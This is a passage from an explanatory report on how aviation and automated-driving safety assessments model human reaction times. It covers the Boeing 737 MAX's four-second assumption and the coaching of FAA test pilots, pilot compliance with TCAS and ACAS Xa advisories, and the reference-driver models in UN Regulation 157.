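According to Aviation Week, Boeing's assumption about response times followed certification standards that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, accepted. At a Senate hearing in October 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that the company had relied on long-standing industry standards for response times and had found a shortfall there. In the exchange published by Senator Cantwell's office (2019), the Boeing engineer John Hamilton also agreed that the company's hazard assessment had been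 wrong in hindsight.

### The ten-second response of 2012

Boeing had evidence against the four-second reaction time several years before the MAX carried passengers. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the condition "catastrophic". The committee's timeline dates the session to 1 November 2012.

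In an internal document from July 2015, Boeing recorded a typical reaction time of about four seconds. It also recorded that the pilot could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding after taking more than 10 seconds to react. Boeing updated the document six times up to 2018 but never gave the 10-second result to the FAA, because no specific rule required it to.

So the four seconds had some basis in measurement. The mistake was to assume that every pilot would respond in a typical time. If response times to this failure are lognormal with a median of four seconds and the spread used in the braking example earlier, about 1 pilot in 230 would take longer than 10 seconds. With twice that spread, nearly 1 in 10 would. One slow pilot is too little evidence to determine which spread is closer to the truth, but the frequency of such slow responses was worth measuring because they end in the loss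 of the aircraft. The House committee reasonably argued that the session should have made Boeing question its assumption.

In a November 2012 email quoted by Aviation Week, a Boeing employee wondered whether pilots who knew about MCAS and had been trained on it would respond quickly enough to the runaway. A colleague who had flown one of the sessions himself and reacted faster replied that the matter needed more analysis.

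In March 2016, Boeing obtained the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and the training material. Muilenburg later said that the company had not wanted to overload pilots with details they did not need. The House committee instead points to minutes from 2013, in which Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would increase the certification and training burden. After the removal, airline pilots would have to match the typical four-second response of Boeing's own test pilots without knowing that MCAS existed.

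Boeing also changed MCAS after the 2012 session. The original design could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6°, and only in conditions that airliners rarely meet. In March 2016, Boeing allowed MCAS to act at lower speeds and to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5°. The time pilots have to respond depends on how far and how fast the nose drops, so a response that was fast enough for the original version might have been too slow for the new one. Aviation Week reports that Boeing did not repeat its safety assessments for the updated software.

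The signs in the two accidents were also less clear than those of a textbook stabiliser runaway. On a 737, another system regularly moves the stabiliser during normal flight, which turns the wheel beside the pilot's knee. The Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash thought a crew who had never heard of MCAS might have mistaken its movements for that system's. The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 MCAS activations.

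The Ethiopian crew briefly used the cutout switches. But the stabiliser was so far out of position that air loads made the hand wheel very hard to turn, and they switched the motor back on. A test that measured only the time to the first correct action would have counted them as having responded. The NRC's method for nuclear plants guards against this error.

### "Get right on that pickle switch"

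After the second crash, regulators grounded the MAX, and Boeing had to convince the FAA that a revised aircraft was safe. That work included more simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

A whistleblower who worked as an FAA safety inspector told the Senate Commerce Committee that, immediately before one of these tests, Boeing officials told the two FAA pilots taking part to "remember, get right on that pickle switch", and that the pilots acknowledged the advice. The pickle switch controls the stabiliser's electric motor and lets a pilot counter MCAS quickly. One of the two was a test pilot from the office that certifies aircraft. The other came from the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which deals with how airlines will fly a new aircraft and what training their pilots need.

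The certification pilot reacted in about four seconds, as Boeing had assumed pilots would. The other pilot took about 16 seconds. That pilot was there only because a second certification pilot had dropped out, so the slow response would not have occurred otherwise.

The prompt revealed almost everything a surprised pilot would have to work out, including that something was about to happen and which control to use. One of the two pilots still took 16 seconds, which is poor support for a four-second assumption. But nobody flew the same test without the prompt, so we cannot calculate how many seconds it saved, and two pilots are too few to show which was more typical.

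The 737 MAX test must have taken place in July 2019, because the Senate report cites an email of 7 August 2019 about further simulator runs that the test had prompted. Anchorage Daily News' *Boeing inappropriately coached FAA test pilots during review of 737 Max* (2020) also gives July 2019, and FlightGlobal gives 2019, but The Irish Times' *Boeing ‘inappropriately coached’ pilots in 737 Max test, Senate report finds* gives 2020. The Senate report dates the test to July 2019 but later says it took place more than a year after the second crash, which would mean the spring of 2020 or later.

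The whistleblower made those further runs with three Southwest Airlines crews in a simulator for the older 737NG, which has no MCAS. The crews faced an ordinary runaway stabiliser and took 7, 9 and 11 seconds to identify it. They took 49, 53 and 62 seconds to complete the corrective procedure, and all three recovered the aircraft.

| Simulator test | Pilots | What they knew beforehand | Response time |
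|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing session, 2012 | One company test pilot | Boeing was developing MCAS | More than 10 s |
| FAA test, July 2019 | Certification test pilot | Which switch to use | About 4 s |
| FAA test, July 2019 | Aircraft Evaluation Group pilot | Which switch to use | About 16 s |
| Whistleblower's runs, July 2019 | Three airline crews | That something abnormal was coming | 7, 9 and 11 s to identify the fault |

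According to FlightGlobal, the whistleblower admitted that three crews were not a statistically adequate sample, and that all of them were experienced and knew they were about to face an abnormal event. Their experience and forewarning strengthen the result, for the same reason as in the ditching runs. These crews still took roughly two to three times as long as Boeing assumed just to identify a simpler fault, and crews with no warning would presumably have been slower.

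The tests give us reasons to reject four seconds as a safe allowance. But none of the pilots in the table was truly surprised, so we cannot use the tests to set a replacement figure or calculate an inflation factor for the MAX.

### What Boeing and the FAA replied

The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had coached the pilots improperly and against testing protocol. It also concluded that the Boeing and FAA officials who ran the test had decided on the outcome beforehand, to confirm the old assumption.

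The first conclusion has better support than the second. An FAA employee confirmed the details and results of the test in an interview with the committee's staff. The committee then tried to question another employee, who it believed was the pilot with the 16-second response, but a government lawyer did not let that person answer. Evidence of what the officials said does not establish why they said it. A Boeing engineer might offer such a reminder out of habit, without any plan to rig the result. The motive makes no difference to the measurement, since the pilots already knew which switch to use.

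Boeing said it took the committee's findings seriously and would continue to review the report, but it did not comment on specific allegations, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Senate Investigators Fault FAA Over Boeing Jet, Safety*. In a statement that Vertical printed, the FAA said it was reviewing the document carefully but objected that the committee itself acknowledged "a number of unsubstantiated allegations" in it.

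To explain why it had not questioned the assumed four-second reaction time earlier, the FAA pointed to the emergency directive it had issued days after the Lion Air crash, which repeated the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. But the directive did not name MCAS, and pilots can only use a procedure after recognising the fault it is meant for. An FAA office began a review of MCAS in January 2019. According to the House committee, the office found in its draft that Boeing had met every certification requirement, but implied that the assumptions about reaction time were faulty. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed.

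### Familiar emergencies at unfamiliar moments

*The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) compared forewarned pilots with surprised ones under the same conditions, which neither investigation did. Eighteen airline pilots faced three emergencies that every airline pilot practises regularly: an aerodynamic stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the emergencies both as they are presented in training and in less predictable circumstances.

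The pilots responded appropriately and much like one another when the emergencies came in the familiar form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied a great deal when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Casner and colleagues suspected that routine training teaches pilots to carry out a response but gives them little practice in recognising when they need it.

A safety assessment that takes its figures from training sessions will therefore assume responses that are too uniform as well as too good.

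Before Flight 1549, US Airways trained its pilots to handle the failure of both engines at 25,000 feet. The exercise always ended with the pilots restarting one engine. The NTSB found that none of the other A320 operators it contacted trained for a double engine failure at low altitude either. A pilot could perform perfectly in every session without ever deciding where to land an aircraft whose engines would not restart.

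Still, 18 pilots in a simulator are a small sample, and they knew they were in a study. They had less reason to be surprised than a crew on a routine flight, so the experiment probably understates the difference. It also did not involve the failure of an automated system. A crew whose automation has failed may, like the MAX crews, have to work out which part of the aircraft's behaviour the automation is causing before they can recognise an emergency they have practised.

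### Changes to certification after the MAX

The first change reduced the need for a fast response. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, on condition that airlines installed revised flight-control software. The new MCAS compares two sensors and acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. A crew that takes 16 seconds to understand what is happening has a much better chance with this design. Boeing had already used similar safeguards on the KC-46, a military tanker. According to the House committee, the tanker's MCAS took data from at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could deactivate it by pulling back on the stick.

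The assumption about pilots' reaction times has proved harder to change. O'Connor reports in *Senate Committee Questions Boeing CEO On MAX Safety* that a joint review by several countries' aviation authorities called in October 2019 for the FAA to revisit its standards on the time pilots need to identify and respond to problems. Aviation Week adds that NTSB experts and others wanted more real-world data behind such assumptions.

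The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, ordered an expert review of the pilot-response assumptions that the FAA and manufacturers rely on, including how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong. It also required operational evaluations of new airliners to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience. That should make the pilots in a test more like those who will fly the aircraft, but they could still be told beforehand which switch to use.

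In August 2024 the FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments, the analyses in which manufacturers classify failures. It set stricter requirements for faults that can stay hidden until a second fault occurs, and brought American rules closer to European ones. How manufacturers classify a failure still depends partly on how the analyst expects the crew to respond.

Neither the Act nor the 2024 rule replaced the four-second assumption with a response time measured in surprised pilots. A manufacturer certifying an airliner in 2025 or 2026 cannot tell from those two texts alone how quickly it may assume pilots will react. A regulator who finds the four-second figure in a safety assessment still has to ask which pilots it came from and what they knew at the time.

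## Ideal pilots in simulations of collision-avoidance systems

Engineers who simulate collision-avoidance systems assume that a pilot responds five seconds after an instruction to climb or descend. Flight recordings support this figure much better than any evidence supported Boeing's assumption of four seconds for the 737 MAX. In the standard simulation, engineers also assume that every pilot obeys every instruction, but US radar data suggest that real pilots disregard roughly four in ten. Forewarning does not contribute to this error because the simulations have no human participants.

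### From a traffic warning to a climb

An airborne collision-avoidance system is a last resort for when two aircraft have come too close despite air traffic control. Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry one, and the current type is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS II. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will reach its closest point. A traffic advisory prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and get ready. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to change or hold the aircraft's vertical speed, for example to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The threshold for issuing one ranges from 15 seconds before the closest point at low altitude to 35 seconds at high altitude. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate to avoid sending both crews in the same vertical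 direction.

Pilots rarely receive a resolution advisory. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) cites an estimate of one per 7,259 flight hours in core European airspace. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every nine years.

TCAS II follows fixed rules. Its intended successor, ACAS Xa, takes its advice from lookup tables that a computer optimised in advance. The designers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and assigned penalties to near collisions and to the various kinds of advisory. The computer then found the action with the lowest penalty for each of a very large number of situations. When simulations showed behaviour the designers disliked, they adjusted the penalties and ran the optimisation again. Stroeve classes this method as a form of offline reinforcement learning,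 which makes ACAS Xa closer to today's AI than TCAS II is.

### Risk ratio and the standard pilot

Near collisions are too rare for engineers to compare two systems by waiting for them. Instead, engineers fit a statistical model to radar tracks, use it to generate hundreds of thousands or millions of encounters between pairs of aircraft, and simulate each encounter with and without the system. They count *near mid-air collisions*, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The usual measure of safety is the risk ratio:

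risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

A risk ratio of 0.1, or 10%, means that the system removes nine-tenths of the risk. A ratio above 1 means that it causes more near collisions than it prevents.

The simulation needs a model of how the pilot responds, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) defines a standard one. The pilot begins to respond 5 seconds after the first advisory and accelerates vertically at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, until the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed. If the advisory changes, the pilot responds to the new one after 2.5 seconds, and accelerates at 0.35 g if the new advisory reverses direction or requires a faster climb or descent. The designers of TCAS built the same assumptions into the system, so it times its advisories for a pilot who responds this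 way.

Suppose a level aircraft receives a climb advisory 25 seconds before the closest approach. The standard pilot waits 5 seconds, takes another 3.1 seconds to reach a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute, and has gained about 460 feet by the time the aircraft pass. A pilot who waits 10 seconds gains about 335 feet. A pilot who ignores the advisory gains no height, so whether pilots respond matters much more than how quickly they respond, unless the advisory comes very late.

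The standard pilot's 5-second response time is realistic as an average. Stroeve summarises an analysis of 79 advisories recorded on board European airliners between 2002 and 2004, in which pilots took about 5 seconds on average to respond to a first advisory, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. Most of them accelerated more gently than 0.25 g. The standard pilot's response is therefore somewhat too brisk and far too uniform, but these faults are minor compared with the assumption that pilots always follow advisories.

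In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) show that TCAS reduces risk much less when one pilot ignores its advisories. They simulated 500,000 encounters drawn from a model of US airspace. With TCAS version 7.1 on both aircraft, the risk ratio was 1.59% when both pilots followed the standard model and 9.61% when one of them ignored the advisories. With an older model of European airspace, the figures were 2.0% and 20.2%. More aircraft in the European model were climbing or descending, which makes it harder for TCAS to predict their altitude.

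Some of the added risk comes from near collisions that would not have happened without TCAS. In the US simulations, these induced events accounted for 0.31 percentage points of the risk ratio when both pilots responded and 4.27 when one did not. A pilot who follows an advisory can fly into the path of one who does not. Failure to follow an advisory contributed to the July 2002 collision between a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 over Überlingen, Germany.

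### How often pilots comply

*Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2018) cites a US radar study that estimated compliance at 41% for climb advisories and 59% for descend advisories. A European study it cites put compliance at 59% for the two together. In Londner and Moss's own larger set of 80,955 US encounters, the aircraft responded as instructed in 56%.

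Newer European figures depend heavily on how the analyst defines compliance. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, a report for the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, examined radar recordings of 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. One of their two methods compared the aircraft's vertical speed with a fixed threshold. But a level aircraft whose pilot follows the ICAO model exactly needs 8.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, so even the ideal pilot would fail a strict check at 8 seconds. Their other method therefore allowed for reaction time and limited acceleration, and they checked the aircraft again after 12 and 16 seconds.

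The share of correct responses varied with the advisory and the method, and was as low as a third. By the more lenient method, according to Stroeve, pilots had done nothing or moved the wrong way after 8 seconds in 10% of all first advisories and 27% of climb and descend advisories. In 31% of cases, they responded in the right direction but too weakly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, published by the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, gives worse figures from EUROCONTROL's research. Pilots followed 38% of advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34%. These figures probably come from the stricter method, because under the lenient one, inaction and opposite manoeuvres together made up only 10% of responses to first advisories.

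EUROCONTROL surveyed 3,800 pilots, and their answers implied that they did not follow about 11% of advisories. Pilots may forget or excuse some cases, but they also know when an advisory ended before they could act. A radar analyst might count such an advisory as not followed.

This definition of compliance can also err in the pilots' favour. Londner and Moss counted a response whenever the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. An aircraft already descending at 700 feet per minute meets that test for a descend advisory even if the pilot does nothing. During approaches to parallel runways, aircraft less than a nautical mile apart that were already descending at 500 to 1,000 feet per minute met the test for descend advisories 99.98% of the time, though some of their pilots may not have reacted at all.

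### Good reasons to ignore an advisory

A pilot who disregards a TCAS advisory may have a good reason. In one analysis of US radar data cited by Londner and Moss, 51% of advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude, the normal distance between traffic flying by visual rules and traffic flying by instruments. Another 12% came during approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft fly close together on purpose. US crews may disregard an advisory if they believe following it would endanger the flight, or if they can see the other aircraft and are sure of staying clear of it. In the EUROCONTROL survey, 45% of the reasons pilots gave for not following an advisory involved seeing or avoiding the other traffic themselves.

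The radar data fit this explanation.

| Situation when the advisory came | Share of encounters | Aircraft that responded |
|---|---|---|
| All encounters | 100% | 56% |
| Not on approach to parallel runways | 68% | 62% |
| On approach to parallel runways | 32% | 45% |
| Advisory opposed the current climb or descent | 35% | 29% |
| Advisory opposed it, on approach to parallel runways | 16% | 7% |

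The last row consists almost entirely of climb advisories to aircraft that were about to land. To obey, a crew would generally have had to abandon the landing because of a nearby aircraft that they expected and could often see.

The compliance figures therefore describe what pilots do in mostly harmless encounters. They are not evidence that 40% of pilots would ignore TCAS with another airliner coming straight at them, but nor can full compliance be assumed, since a pilot who has met only needless advisories has some reason to expect the next one to be needless too. In EUROCONTROL's data, vertical separation at the closest point improved when pilots followed the advisory correctly and worsened when they did not.

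### One average for every encounter

Validation studies do not ignore disobedience altogether. According to Stroeve, analysts usually run one simulation in which both pilots always respond and another in which one of them never does, and mix the results:

P<sub>R</sub> = R × P<sub>both respond</sub> + (1 − R) × P<sub>one responds</sub>

Here P<sub>R</sub> is the probability of a near mid-air collision when the response rate is R. The formula leaves out encounters in which neither pilot responds. TCAS has no effect in those encounters, so their risk ratio is 100%. The table applies the formula to the US risk ratios from Espindle and colleagues and adds the missing case, assuming that the two pilots decide independently.

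| Response rate | Risk ratio by the usual formula | Risk ratio if both pilots can ignore TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| 80% | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| 60% | 4.8% | 21% |

If pilots respond to 60% of their advisories, both pilots ignore them in 16% of encounters, and these encounters account for about three-quarters of the remaining risk. The inflation factor relative to ideal pilots would be about 13. This is probably too high for real airspace, because the calculation assumes that pilots are as likely to ignore TCAS in a dangerous encounter as in a harmless one.

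Londner and Moss sought to replace that assumption with data. They used recordings made between 2008 and 2016 by a network of US radars, mostly around large airports, and kept encounters in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. For each encounter they recorded 14 variables, including the aircraft's type, its vertical speed, its distance from the other aircraft and whether the aircraft responded.

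Londner and Moss then built a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probabilities of several variables depend on one another. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. They used software to search for an arrangement of arrows that represented the data well. They required causes to come before effects, so the geometry of the encounter could influence the pilot's response but not the reverse, and they limited each node to five incoming arrows to keep the network simple.

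In the network they chose, five variables determined the probability that the pilot would respond. The most influential was whether the advisory opposed the aircraft's current vertical motion, followed by whether the aircraft was approaching parallel runways. The other three were whether the advisory was to climb or descend, the horizontal distance between the aircraft, and the aircraft's vertical speed. A lookup table gives the probability for each of the 336 combinations of these variables.

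Londner and Moss applied the table to almost four million simulated encounters, weighted by how likely each was in US airspace. They compared three response models: pilots who always respond, pilots who have a 66% chance of responding in every encounter, and pilots whose chance of responding comes from the table. The 66% was the average of the table's probabilities over the simulated encounters, so the second and third models had the same average response rate. In all three models, pilots who responded used the standard delay and acceleration.

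Using the table instead of the flat 66% raised the estimated risk ratio by 21% when both aircraft had TCAS and by 11% when only one did. These increases are relative, so a risk ratio of 0.20 would rise to about 0.24 in the first case and 0.22 in the second. The calculation covered only encounters that began with a climb or descend advisory, which made up about 20% of the weighted encounters but accounted for 88% of the risk.

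The difference arises because pilots in the model were less likely to respond in the encounters where responding did most good. If p is the probability of a response in an encounter and b is the reduction in collision probability that a response brings, then for encounters with one TCAS aircraft

actual risk − risk estimated from the average p = −Cov(p, b)

When p tends to be low where b is high, the covariance, Cov(p, b), is negative and the average underestimates the risk. If pilots responded most readily when responding mattered most, the average would overestimate the risk.

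In an invented example, 90% of encounters have a 1% chance of a near collision, 10% have an 80% chance, and a pilot's response always prevents it. Pilots respond in 70% of the mild encounters and 30% of the severe ones, an average of 66%. A flat model, which applies that average to every encounter, gives a risk ratio of 34%. The true ratio is 66%, almost twice as high, because nearly all the risk lies in the severe encounters, where most pilots don't respond.

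An earlier version of the study, *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017), also tried a flat rate of 86% for all encounters. This figure combined the 66% with an assumed 100% for encounters that began with other kinds of advisory. Collision risk was lower with the flat rate than with a model that kept the two groups separate, and it was highest with the lookup table.

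The argument about covariance is sound, but the 21% figure is less certain. Londner and Moss point out that the simulated encounters where responding helped most were typically head-on and level, while the real encounters in the same rows of the table were more varied. Some were parallel departures and similar procedures in which the crews probably had each other in sight and could safely ignore TCAS. The radar data do not show what the crews could see. The low response rates in the most dangerous simulated encounters may therefore come partly from pilots who were in no danger, and the true underestimate could be smaller than 21%. Radar data may never settle this, because the most important encounters are very rare.

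### TCAS II against ACAS Xa

Stroeve compared the two systems using several models of pilot response. Each set contained 50,000 artificial encounters at about 12,000 feet, with the same system on both aircraft. Stroeve estimated probabilities by Monte Carlo simulation, running each encounter 20 times with random variation in the sensors and, in some scenarios, in the pilots.

In one of these models, each pilot had a 10% chance of ignoring every advisory in the encounter, and the pilots who responded did so with delays and accelerations that varied around the standard values. The table shows how many near mid-air collisions still occurred per 1,000 encounters that would all have ended in one without the system.

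| Flight paths | TCAS II, standard pilots | ACAS Xa, standard pilots | TCAS II, 10% ignore it | ACAS Xa, 10% ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.001 | 0 | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| With turns | 2.08 | 0.05 | 13.4 | 11.9 |
| With changes of vertical speed | 1.80 | 1.60 | 16.3 | 15.4 |
| With both | 3.93 | 3.43 | 19.5 | 21.1 |

When the aircraft were turning and the pilots were ideal, TCAS II left about 44 times as many near collisions as ACAS Xa. With imperfect pilots, TCAS II left only about 13% more. Both pilots ignore their advisories in 1% of encounters, so every figure in the last two columns is at least 10 near collisions per 1,000 encounters, however good the advice is. With the response rates in the US radar data, and the same assumption of independence, that minimum would be above 100.

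The ranking of the two systems also changed. In the most complicated encounters, ACAS Xa did better than the other system with standard pilots but worse when 10% of pilots ignored it, and both differences were larger than the statistical uncertainty.

Variable timing mattered much less. When every pilot responded but with varying delays and accelerations, near collisions in the turning encounters rose from 2.08 to 2.34 per 1,000 for TCAS II and from about 0.05 to 0.28 for ACAS Xa. The second increase is sixfold, but from a very low base. A system optimised against a simulated pilot may depend more on that pilot's behaviour than one that follows general rules, but Stroeve's simulations do not establish that this caused the sixfold increase.

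In a third model, pilots who ignored the first advisory still had a 90% chance of following a later one. For straight flight paths with TCAS II, this reduced near collisions to 1.2 per 1,000, from 11.1 when pilots stuck to their first decision. EUROCONTROL's radar data suggest that pilots comply better with later advisories, although there is less evidence on how much better.

Stroeve concluded that non-responding pilots contribute far more to the remaining risk than the choice between TCAS II and ACAS Xa. Higher rates of disobedience would strengthen that conclusion. The reversal in the last row of the table is weaker evidence about real airspace, because the study gave complicated encounters as much weight as simple ones, used a development version of ACAS Xa and left out some of the position data that ACAS Xa can use. Stroeve reports that when EUROCONTROL validated a change to ACAS Xa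 using encounters modelled on European radar data, ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS II when pilots followed the advisories, and 47% safer when one pilot did not.

### Measuring only the logic

Engineers can reasonably defend using the standard pilot because they are testing the logic (the rules or tables that choose the advisory) and can't redesign the crew. If the simulated pilots behave identically in both runs, any difference in the risk ratio must come from the logic. A realistic response model would add noise and tie the result to one airspace and one decade. Airlines can deal with pilots who don't follow advisories separately, through training.

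Simulating ideal pilots works well when engineers want to know which of two versions is better and the answer is the same for every plausible pilot. Espindle and colleagues checked whether this was true of the upgrade from TCAS version 7.0 to 7.1. The upgrade reduced the risk ratio from 1.61% to 1.59% when both pilots responded, and from 9.85% to 9.61% when one did not. Keeping the old version carried more risk at every response rate they considered, so they could recommend the upgrade without knowing how often real pilots comply.

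The defence fails when somebody reads the same 1.59% as the risk that remains for passengers. That risk depends on both the machine and the pilots, and the simulation used ideal pilots rather than real ones.

Assuming ideal pilots can also distort a comparison between systems, because a system's logic affects whether pilots obey it. Suppose an encounter has a 50% chance of a near collision, which falls to 10% if the pilot climbs and 14% if the pilot descends. Climbing is the better advice if pilots always obey. But in the US data, excluding parallel approaches, pilots followed 58% of climb advisories and 69% of descend advisories. At those rates, the risk is about 27% after advice to climb and 25% after advice to descend, so a system that advises descending would look worse in the standard test but be safer in use. Londner and Moss warn that assuming the same response rate for every advisory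 can likewise favour a system whose advisories pilots tend to ignore when they matter most.

ACAS Xa could benefit from the same effect. In the EUROCONTROL validation, it issued about 60% fewer advisories than TCAS II. If fewer unnecessary advisories led pilots to trust it more, its real advantage would be larger than any simulation with fixed response rates can show. Confirming this would require compliance data from aircraft that use it.

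A risk ratio calculated with ideal pilots is a fair measure of progress between similar versions of a system if engineers repeat the comparison with pilots who respond late or not at all. Without that check, it shows only the best result the system could achieve.

### When the autopilot responds

Some Airbus aircraft can follow a resolution advisory automatically through the autopilot. Stroeve mentions this as a technical remedy for poor compliance but did not simulate it. The earlier arithmetic gives an idea of how much it could help, assuming the autopilot performs as well as the standard pilot and the crew do not override it. When both aircraft rely on pilots who respond 60% of the time, the risk ratio is 21%. It falls to 4.8% if one aircraft responds automatically and to 1.6% if both do. The usual formula understates the risk for two human crews but is correct for an encounter between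 one automated aircraft and one human crew.

With automatic response, the five seconds and 0.25 g also become a specification that engineers can check by testing the autopilot, rather than an assumption about pilots.

The autopilot would, however, also obey the needless advisories. Many crews would have to abandon landings on parallel runways or override the system, and frequent overriding would again leave advisories unfollowed. An autopilot also cannot follow resolution advisories that TCAS does not issue. Michalski and Drozdowski found that a small number of aircraft fly through core European airspace every day with TCAS out of service or in a mode that issues only traffic advisories.

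## Reference drivers used to approve automated vehicles

In the collision-avoidance simulations, a more reliable pilot made the system look safer. A reference driver who reacts too quickly instead makes an automated car look worse than it is, because the car is judged against that simulated driver. One who reacts too slowly makes the car look better than it is.

A UN regulation on motorway driving contains two reference drivers. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both models on real near-crashes. One mostly braked later than the human drivers had, and the other mostly braked earlier.

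### Why regulators use a human yardstick

Regulators cannot require that an automated vehicle never crashes, because no braking system can prevent a collision when another car swerves into the vehicle's lane two metres ahead at a much lower speed. Serious crashes are also too rare for regulators to compare the vehicle's crash rate with that of human drivers before it goes on sale, which is when an approval authority has to decide. The average human crash rate is also a rather low standard, because it includes crashes by drivers who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone.

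*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) instead compares the vehicle with a "competent and careful" human driver. It applies to automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed at up to 130 km/h on roads that have a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The system can ask the driver to take over, but if the driver does not respond, it must carry out a manoeuvre that minimises risk. In Europe, a vehicle must comply with the regulation before it may use such a system on highways.

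Under the regulation, a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle, and the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex explains how to decide what is preventable in three situations:

- a cut-in, where another vehicle suddenly merges in front of the automated one
- a cut-out, where the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and may reveal a stationary one
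- a sudden deceleration by the vehicle ahead

Each situation has many variants, with different speeds and distances. An assessor simulates the reference driver in each one. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, it counts as preventable and the automated vehicle must avoid it too. Otherwise the collision counts as unpreventable, and the vehicle can only make it less severe.

The annex offers the models only as guidance and states that an automated vehicle may prevent some crashes that a person could not. Elsewhere, the regulation imposes a stricter duty, requiring the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. But an assessor still needs some way to tell which collisions the vehicle could have avoided, and the models are readily available for this.

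### The first model in a cut-in

The first model follows four rules when a car in the next lane moves over:

1. The other car can wander up to 0.375 m to either side of the centre of its lane without causing any response.
2. Once it goes further than that, the reference driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to begin braking.
3. The driver brakes only if the *time to collision*, which is the distance between the cars divided by the speed at which it is shrinking, is less than 2 s.
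4. Braking builds up over 0.6 s to 7.6 m/s² and stays there. The driver never steers.

The two delays add up to 1.15 s, a plausible response time for a surprised driver, since it falls within the 1.0 to 1.3 s that Summala gave for unalerted drivers in urgent situations. Olleja and colleagues note that the regulation gives no source or rationale for its values, although a document from the Japanese car manufacturers' association provides some background.

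A hypothetical case illustrates the model's threshold. An automated car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h). A car in the next lane, travelling at 20 m/s, changes lane quickly, moving sideways at 1.5 m/s. The distance between them shrinks by 10 m every second.

The reference driver gets 11.5 m closer to the other car during the 1.15 s response time. Braking to match its speed takes up another 9.5 m of the gap, so the driver avoids the crash only if the other car was at least 21 m ahead when it left the 0.375 m zone. If it was 18 m ahead, the driver starts braking with 6.5 m left and hits it at a relative speed of nearly 7 m/s (about 24 km/h), a crash the assessor would class as unpreventable.

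The third rule makes no difference to this result, because the time to collision is already below 2 s when the driver is ready to brake. The rule matters at closing speeds above about 26 m/s, where a driver who waits until the time to collision falls to 2 s cannot avoid the crash with this much braking, even after seeing the other car from far away.

### The second model and anticipation

The first model either brakes fully or does nothing. Careful drivers often slow down earlier, when they suspect another driver is about to do something. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) argued in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* that the models then in the regulation ignored this defensive driving. They proposed the Fuzzy Safety Model, which became the regulation's second reference driver.

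The second model first checks whether the two cars' paths could cross by comparing the time the other car would take to close the sideways gap with the time the automated car would take to pass it. If they could cross, the model rates how unsafe the distance is on a scale from 0 to 1. It is "fuzzy" because a distance can be partly unsafe. The model brakes in proportion to this rating, at up to 4 m/s² while the danger is still developing and up to 6 m/s² when it is critical. Its reaction time is 0.75 s.

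Mattas and colleagues found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable scenarios. They compared four models and judged their own the best at classifying real traffic. However, the data came from everyday motorway driving, which contains many careful drivers and very few emergencies.

The model can be very cautious. Suppose the slower car in the earlier example is 60 m ahead and drifts towards the automated car's lane at 0.3 m/s. Both cars are 5 m long, and there is 1.7 m between their sides. The drift would close that gap in 5.7 s, but the automated car would need about 7 s to get past, so their paths could cross. Under the regulation's formula, 60 m is fully unsafe at these speeds for a driver who wants to brake comfortably. The model therefore begins braking after 0.75 s and builds up to 4 m/s² if the drift continues.

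By then the other car has moved less than 25 cm, which may be normal wandering within the lane, and the first model would not have reacted.

### Thirty-eight near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues examined how both models perform in emergencies that real drivers had faced. They took their cases from SHRP2, an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving on public roads for up to three years. The volunteers knew that their cars contained cameras but had no warning of when another car would cut in, so the cut-ins surprised them as they would in everyday driving.

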